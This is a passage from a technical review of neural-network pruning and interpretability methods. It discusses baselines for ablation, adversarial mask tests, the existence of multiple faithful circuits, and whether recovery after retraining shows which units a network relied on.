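Khakzar and colleagues prove that an inactive unit has a Shapley value of zero if the baseline is zero. Ablating such a unit changes nothing, whichever other units are present, because it is already at its baseline. They defend the zero baseline by arguing that a positive activation in a ReLU network signals that a feature is present, and zero signals that it is missing.

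But the absence of a feature can also affect the answer. In the network with units r and e, suppose A is on and B is off. Both r and e are 0, and the output is correctly 0. Setting e to zero has no effect because it is already 0. If an experimenter instead copies in e's activation from a run with both inputs off, e becomes 1 and so does the output. The network gives the right answer partly because e is 0. The same may be true of the quiet units in Hayne and colleagues' study.

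Some of the units that Khakzar and colleagues count as irrelevant may therefore have influenced the original output by staying inactive. The pruned network may still work differently from the full one. When A and B are both on, e is inactive in the full network but must be active in the pruned one. Comparing each kept unit's activation before and after pruning reveals this difference without requiring a choice of baseline. A large change suggests that the pruned network may be producing the same output in a different way.

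The corrupted prompts in Edge Pruning can prevent this mistake, but they introduce another. Suppose both inputs are on in the original prompt, and only A is on in the corrupted one. If an experimenter keeps only e and gives the other units their corrupted activations, e stays at 0 and the output falls to 0, so e alone no longer works. The smallest set that preserves the output is now b and r. Both belong to the route the full network used, but the set omits a because its activation is the same on both prompts. The full network still needs a, since setting it to zero would make the output 0.

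### Masks chosen to cause failure

A stricter test restores the discarded parts in different combinations and checks whether the output ever changes. In the example with both inputs on, keeping e fails this test because restoring a alone switches e off, and the output becomes 0. Keeping a, b and r passes because e stays at 0 no matter how far its gate is open.

Any set that passes this test also contains every unit that is necessary by itself, meaning every unit whose removal from the intact network destroys the output. If a set leaves out such a unit, one of the combinations restores all the other discarded units, which gives the intact network without that unit, so the set fails. The usual test of sufficiency doesn't guarantee this. For example, e passed it alone, although removing r from the intact network destroys the output.

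In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) apply the stricter test to parts of weight matrices. They divide the matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces called subcomponents, which add up approximately to the original matrices. About 10,000 of these pieces are in use across the dataset, and an average of 205 matter at each position. A second network predicts each piece's causal importance *g*, a number from 0 to 1, at each position. The piece's mask value can then be anything from *g* to 1, so it should be safe to remove any fraction of a piece whose importance is 0.

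Testing every combination is impossible, so Bushnaq and colleagues sample some masks at random and use gradient ascent to search for "adversarial" masks, meant to change the output as much as possible. Training then adjusts the pieces and their importance values so that neither kind of mask changes the output much.

They give two reasons for this. First, a test that always removes two cancelling pieces together would wrongly label both unimportant. Second, a decomposition could memorise its data. For each training example, it could include an invented piece that gives the right output and declare every other piece unimportant on that example. Each invented piece would pass the usual test of sufficiency without revealing anything about how the model works. This trick fails when other pieces can be active at the same time.

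To study a single prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues gave the model "The princess lost" and looked for the pieces responsible for predicting "her" as the next word. They kept the decomposition fixed and learned new importance values for this prediction, with and without the sampled masks. The table shows the probability of "her", which was 0.586 in the intact model.

| How they chose the pieces | Pieces kept | Importance values as mask | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
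|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance values as the only mask | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | under 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Pruning with random masks alone produced a set of 14 pieces, but adversarial masks again reduced the probability to below 0.0005.

The set of six is incomplete but not arbitrary. Its pieces form two routes, one that carries information about gender from "princess" to "lost", and one that responds to the verb and favours a pronoun. The six pieces correspond almost exactly to the strongest pieces in the two main routes of the larger set. They also produce "her" after "The lady lost", but give it a much higher probability than the full model does, because they leave out computations that would favour other words. Someone who saw only the six might conclude that the rest of the model was interfering with the prediction.

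Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem probably affects much of the earlier work that finds circuits with learned masks. Their experiment is a reason to check, but it does not show that Edge Pruning has the problem. They trained the small set to give "her" a high probability, whereas Edge Pruning trains a circuit to match all of the model's predictions, which penalises probabilities that are too high as well as too low. The larger set was also overconfident under ordinary masks, so adversarial training did not fix the overconfidence.

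Passing an adversarial test also depends on how long the search for a damaging mask runs. On general text, the divergence from the full model was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.84 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness than this, but they don't think it should be complete, because a long enough search can combine tiny effects from many pieces that play almost no part in normal use. They suggest requiring robustness to the kinds of removal that researchers might realistically carry out, so the number of "important" pieces is still partly a matter of judgement.

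### Several sets can pass the same test

Even a perfect search for damaging masks could still leave more than one answer. In the capped sum from the first section, either neuron is enough whatever happens to the other. In the backup network from the previous section, the output is x + f, where f = u − x supplies whatever is missing from x. The table uses an input of u = 1 and compares the ordinary test, which silences all the other units, with the strict test, which allows any setting of their gates. The intact output is 1 in every case.

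| Network | Units kept | Output with the others silenced | Lowest output for any setting of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule and exception, both inputs on | e | 1 | 0 |
| Rule and exception, both inputs on | a, b and r | 1 | 1 |
| Capped sum | either neuron | 1 | 1 |
| Backup | x | 1 | 1 |
| Backup | f | 1 | 1 |

In the backup network, f passes the strict test although it is inactive in the intact network. The test shows that f could produce the output under all these conditions, but not that it normally does. To find out whether it does, we can check f's activation in the intact network, as with the pruned networks in Khakzar and colleagues' study.

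Yavuz found small groups of neurons in which different subsets could produce the same answer, which is direct evidence of such alternatives in real language models. Bhaskar and colleagues' largest experiment also suggests that they exist. They gave CodeLlama-13B logical expressions to evaluate, either with instructions or with worked examples, and found a circuit for each kind of prompt. Each circuit kept less than 0.04% of the model's 3.88 million edges (at most about 1,550) and matched the full model's performance. The larger circuit contained 62.7% of the smaller one's edges.

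Each circuit also did well on the other kind of prompt. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model uses shared mechanisms for both, which is reasonable given the overlap. But the result also means that two circuits that differ substantially can do the same task. The shared edges alone performed significantly above chance, so they contain part of the mechanism.

García-Carrasco and colleagues compared their pruned versions of GPT-2 small with circuits from earlier manual analyses. They had identified the acronym circuit themselves, and other researchers the other two. The third task in the table is to complete a date range such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. All figures are averages over five runs.

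| Task | Accuracy, only heads pruned | Hand-found heads kept | Accuracy, heads and MLP blocks pruned | Hand-found heads kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acronyms | 99.9% | 20% | 78.6% | 40% |
| Indirect object identification | 100% | 57% | 96.5% | 36% |
| Later year | 100% | 38% | 99.8% | 25% |

Most of the pruned models were almost perfectly accurate, although all but one kept fewer than half of the heads found by hand. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that some of the missing heads contributed very little, and that mean ablation can replace others with a constant. For acronyms and later years, the pruned models contained almost no heads from outside the circuits found by hand, so they look like reduced versions of those circuits rather than alternatives.

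For indirect object identification, by contrast, the pruned model kept roughly 14 heads from the hand-found circuit and seven from outside it when only heads could be removed. García-Carrasco and colleagues emphasise that only 6% of the outside heads survived, but most of GPT-2's heads are outside the circuit, so that 6% made up about a third of the pruned model's heads. The manual analysis may have missed some of these heads, and others may matter only after pruning. Comparing their activity in the intact and pruned models would help distinguish the two cases.

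Another check is to repeat the search from a different starting point. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their decomposition with different random seeds and matched each piece to its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training (1 would mean identical pieces). The pieces were therefore far more similar across runs than chance would predict, but they were not the same. Bushnaq and colleagues think it quite possible that a network has a range of equally faithful decompositions.

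## Does recovery after retraining show that the right neurons were removed?

Mask learning leaves a network's weights unchanged, but pruning in practice usually includes retraining. Engineers train a large network, score its units, remove those with the lowest scores, and then retrain what remains (also called fine-tuning). Retraining changes the remaining weights, so the final accuracy measures what the smaller network can learn. Even if accuracy returns to its old level, the original network may have relied heavily on the units that were removed.

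### Damage before and after retraining

Suppose two independent signals, u and v, each have an average of 0 and an average square of 1. A trained network computes

y = a + 0.5d,

where neuron a copies u and neuron d copies v. A third neuron, b, has an activation of 2u but an outgoing weight of 0. An experimenter removes one neuron, records the average squared error, and then retrains only the outgoing weights.

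| Neuron removed | Error before retraining | Error after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 |
| d | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| b | 0 | 0 |

Removing neuron a does the most damage at first, but retraining raises b's outgoing weight to 0.5 and eliminates the error. Only d carries v, so the damage from removing d remains after retraining. The error after retraining therefore ranks d above a, reversing their order by removal effect. If retraining could also change the incoming weights, b could learn to copy v, and the network would recover fully from losing any one neuron.

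### Random filters recover too

Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Recovering from Random Pruning*, compared several scores with random choice in image networks already trained on ImageNet. They pruned VGG-16 one layer at a time, from last to first, and retrained briefly after each. They then retrained the whole network on a tenth of the training data, or on all of it for the last column of the table. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and the intact network reached 69%.

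| Score | 25% of filters removed | 50% removed | 75% removed | 50% removed, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size | 66.7 | 59.3 | 43.6 | 67.6 |
| Random choice | 65.0 | 56.9 | 41.5 | 67.0 |
| Mean activation | 65.2 | 57.0 | 40.9 | 66.6 |
| Gradient size | 63.6 | 54.3 | 37.9 | 66.6 |

Only pruning by weight size consistently beat random pruning, and retraining on all the data cut its lead from 2.4 percentage points to 0.6. When the network had to recognise only 52 classes and half its filters were removed, keeping the filters with the largest gradients on those classes gave 79.5% accuracy, compared with 82.0% for random pruning.

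Mittal and colleagues attribute this result to the network's plasticity, its ability to adapt to damage. Plasticity cannot fully explain it, because random pruning also did no more harm than pruning by score before retraining, except in the first four layers. The scores apparently predicted immediate damage poorly when a large part of a layer was removed at once. The study's gradient score also differs from the Taylor score because it leaves out how much removal changes the unit's output.

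### Starting again from random weights

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, also pruned trained networks, but then discarded the remaining weights and trained the smaller networks from scratch. For methods that remove whole filters or larger parts, this usually worked at least as well as fine-tuning. A pruned ResNet-34 reached 73.0% accuracy on ImageNet when trained from scratch and 72.6% when fine-tuned. For methods that remove individual weights, fine-tuning did better on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 with 60% of its convolutional weights removed reached 76.1% when fine-tuned and 74.9% when trained from scratch.

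Four of the methods they tested fix the number of filters in each layer in advance. With these methods, the network trained from scratch has the same shape whichever filters the score selects, so its success cannot be evidence that the score selected the right ones.

Other researchers dispute the result. Liu and colleagues trained the small ImageNet networks for up to twice as many passes through the data as the large ones, but fine-tuned for only 20 passes. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) reports that fine-tuning does better for filter pruning with a better schedule of learning rates (the sizes of the training steps). The tests in *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) also generally favour fine-tuning, by a clear margin on ImageNet. But this dispute is about whether inherited weights help, and filters chosen at random inherit trained weights too. An advantage for fine-tuning would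 therefore not show that a score had kept the right filters.

A score can still be useful for deciding how many units each layer needs. Liu and colleagues used Network Slimming to remove 60% of VGG-16's filters. The method kept nearly all the filters in layers 2 to 6 but only about 48 of the 512 in layer 11. Networks built to these proportions were more efficient than networks pruned evenly, even when trained from scratch. This advantage often disappeared in ResNets and DenseNets.

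In *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) separated how many weights a method keeps in each layer from which weights it keeps. They mainly tested networks trained from their initial random weights. Two of the methods, SNIP and GraSP, choose weights before any training. The lottery ticket method trains the full network, removes the smallest weights and resets the rest to their initial values.

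Su and colleagues gave these methods scrambled images and random labels for the pruning step, then trained the resulting networks on the real data. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not fall, nor did it fall when they randomly rearranged which weights each layer kept. They then pruned weights at random, using a simple rule that keeps a smaller share in deeper layers. With 98% of its weights removed this way, a ResNet-32 reached 89.1% accuracy, compared with 87.9% to 89.2% for the three methods.

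These results provide little evidence about what a trained network depends on, because SNIP and GraSP are applied before training. Not all methods of this kind fail the tests. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) describes one whose selections clearly outperform both shuffled masks and masks made by reversing its scores.

Su and colleagues also tested a method that keeps the trained weights. After they removed 95% of a ResNet-32's weights and retrained it, its accuracy was 93.0%. Shuffling the surviving weights among the surviving positions in each layer lowered it to 91.3%, about the same as resetting them to their initial values. So the trained values are useful in their original positions. But the shuffle doesn't change which positions are kept, so it doesn't test whether the method chose the right weights to keep.

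### Does the loss before retraining predict the result?

Feng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, directly tested the link between immediate damage and recovery. They define oracle pruning as removing the set of units whose removal raises the training loss least. This accounts for the joint effect of all the removals, whereas the oracle used by Molchanov and colleagues measured the effect of removing each unit on its own.

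Feng and colleagues took a trained network, removed a chosen share of its units and recorded the training loss. They then retrained the pruned network and measured its accuracy on test data. They repeated this with many selections of units, training about 37,000 models. LeNet5-Mini, a toy network, has only ten filters in a layer, so they could try all 252 ways of removing five. For most larger networks, they drew many random selections, each removing half of every pruned layer.

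To compare the two measurements, they used Kendall's correlation,

τ = (C − D) / (½ n(n − 1)),

where n is the number of pruned networks. C counts the pairs in which the network with the higher loss also has the higher final accuracy, and D counts the pairs in which it has the lower. If low loss before retraining leads to high accuracy afterwards, τ is negative. They called oracle pruning valid if τ was below −0.2 and the p-value was under 5%. This is a lenient standard. At −0.2, the network with the lower loss finishes ahead in 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

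| Network and data | Units removed | τ with final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet5-Mini, handwritten digits | 20% of one layer | −0.76 to −0.60 |
| LeNet5-Mini, handwritten digits | 50% of one layer | −0.60 to −0.51 |
| LeNet5-Mini, handwritten digits | 80% of one layer | −0.44 to 0.24 |
| LeNet5-Mini, handwritten digits | 50% of three layers | −0.14 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 50% of each pruned layer | 0.02 |
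| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 50% of each layer | 0.01 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 50% of each pruned layer | 0.19 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 50% of each layer | 0.16 |

Oracle pruning was valid only in the toy network, and mostly when little was pruned. The correlation between loss before retraining and accuracy afterward weakened with harder datasets and with wider or deeper versions of the toy network. In VGG-19, 71% of the sampled networks finished with higher accuracy than the one with the lowest loss before retraining. The figure was 25% for ResNet-56 and 37% for ResNet-18, so the lowest-loss network beat most others there. Each percentage depends on how well a single network recovered.

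Feng and colleagues also tested two pruning scores on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100. They added up the scores of everything removed and correlated the total with final accuracy. The correlation was −0.006 for weight size (p = 0.91) and 0.046 for the first-order Taylor score (p = 0.39). Neither is distinguishable from zero, though they read the negative sign as support for weight size and the positive sign as evidence against the Taylor score. The loss was still not a useful predictor when they removed the units in five rounds and retrained after each.

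The results for large networks are limited by random sampling. Random halves of a wide layer tend to resemble one another, and a sample of them probably contains no exceptionally good selection, so a correlation near zero does not show that careful selection would bring no benefit. The vision transformer, ViT-B/16, is an extreme case. All ten pruned versions had losses between 6.98 and 7.07, slightly worse than the loss of about 6.91 (ln 1,000) from guessing evenly among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Pruning had effectively destroyed every version, so their order before retraining meant little. The exhaustive tests on LeNet5-Mini avoid this sampling problem, but the correlation still broke down in two of the three layers at the largest cut.

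The loss before retraining is the removal effect of the whole group of units. Even if it fails to predict recovery, it may still accurately measure what the trained network was using, as it did for neuron a in the example above. Accuracy after the first 10% of retraining did predict the final accuracy well. An engineer who plans to retrain should therefore compare candidates by their accuracy at that point, but the result would be even weaker evidence of what the original network was using.

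### Retraining to test an explanation

Interpretability researchers sometimes retrain networks to test attribution methods. If accuracy falls when they delete the pixels that a method ranks highest, the network may have depended on those pixels, or it may have failed because it had never seen images with missing pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed Remove and Retrain (ROAR) to address this ambiguity. ROAR replaces the highest-ranked pixels with an average value in every training and test image, then trains a new network from random weights on the altered images. As in Khakzar and colleagues' pixel test, a sharper fall in accuracy indicates a better ranking.

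When Hooker and colleagues replaced a randomly chosen 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on the altered pictures reached 63.5%. Judged by accuracy after retraining, the pixel rankings from plain gradients and integrated gradients were no better than random rankings.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the ranking. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. If accuracy does not fall, the original network may not have used those pixels, or it may have relied on them while the retrained network learned to use others. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) adds that ROAR tests which variables matter for a model's accuracy, not for any specific prediction.

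Even a fall in accuracy after retraining can be misleading. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs. A retrained network reached 71% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% when they formed one random rectangle. Under ROAR, the rectangle would count as a much better explanation, although neither choice used any information about the network. Blurring an attribution map cannot add such information either, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons.

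ROAR removes pixels, and the objection is stronger for neurons. A new network trained without a pixel can only use other pixels that carry similar information. Removing a neuron usually leaves its inputs in place, so retraining can build a replacement, as happened with the location-name neurons in the first section.

### Language models with little or no retraining

*CRePE* (2026) explains that pruning without retraining is attractive for large language models because they are often too expensive to retrain. Without retraining, the choice of score matters much more. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) reports that Wanda and SparseGPT do much better than pruning by weight size. SparseGPT uses approximate second derivatives to choose which weights to remove, and it also updates the ones it keeps.

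The paper then added a reconstruction step, which adjusts the remaining weights to repair pruning errors in each part of the model. The gaps between methods shrank as models got larger, and pruning by weight size sometimes matched or slightly beat SparseGPT. Part of the more complex methods' advantage therefore came from compensating for the lack of this adjustment. Wanda's results without reconstruction are more relevant than SparseGPT's to what a trained network depends on, because Wanda leaves the surviving weights as trained.

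Gradient-based scores do not guarantee good pruning results. *PALS* (2026) reports that using them to decide how much to prune from each layer of a language model gave worse results than a random allocation. That test varied only how much was pruned from each layer, so it does not show that gradients rank neurons within a layer badly.

When engineers do retrain a language model, its recovery depends on what they measure. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) fits curves to the decline in performance as pruning increases, where a larger exponent means a steeper decline. Fine-tuning on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, lowered the exponent for predicting text from about 0.73 to 0.47, but question answering recovered much less. The paper suggests that fine-tuning does not easily restore a model's ability to retrieve specific knowledge. The choice of training text may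 also contribute, since fine-tuning on articles directly trains the model to predict text but not to answer questions.

Pruning more of a model does not always make it perform worse after retraining, either. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) reports that, after fine-tuning, versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model pruned by 10% and 15% outperformed the version pruned by 5%. Because fine-tuning also changed the rest of the model in each version, this result does not show that the additional units removed by the larger cuts were harmful.
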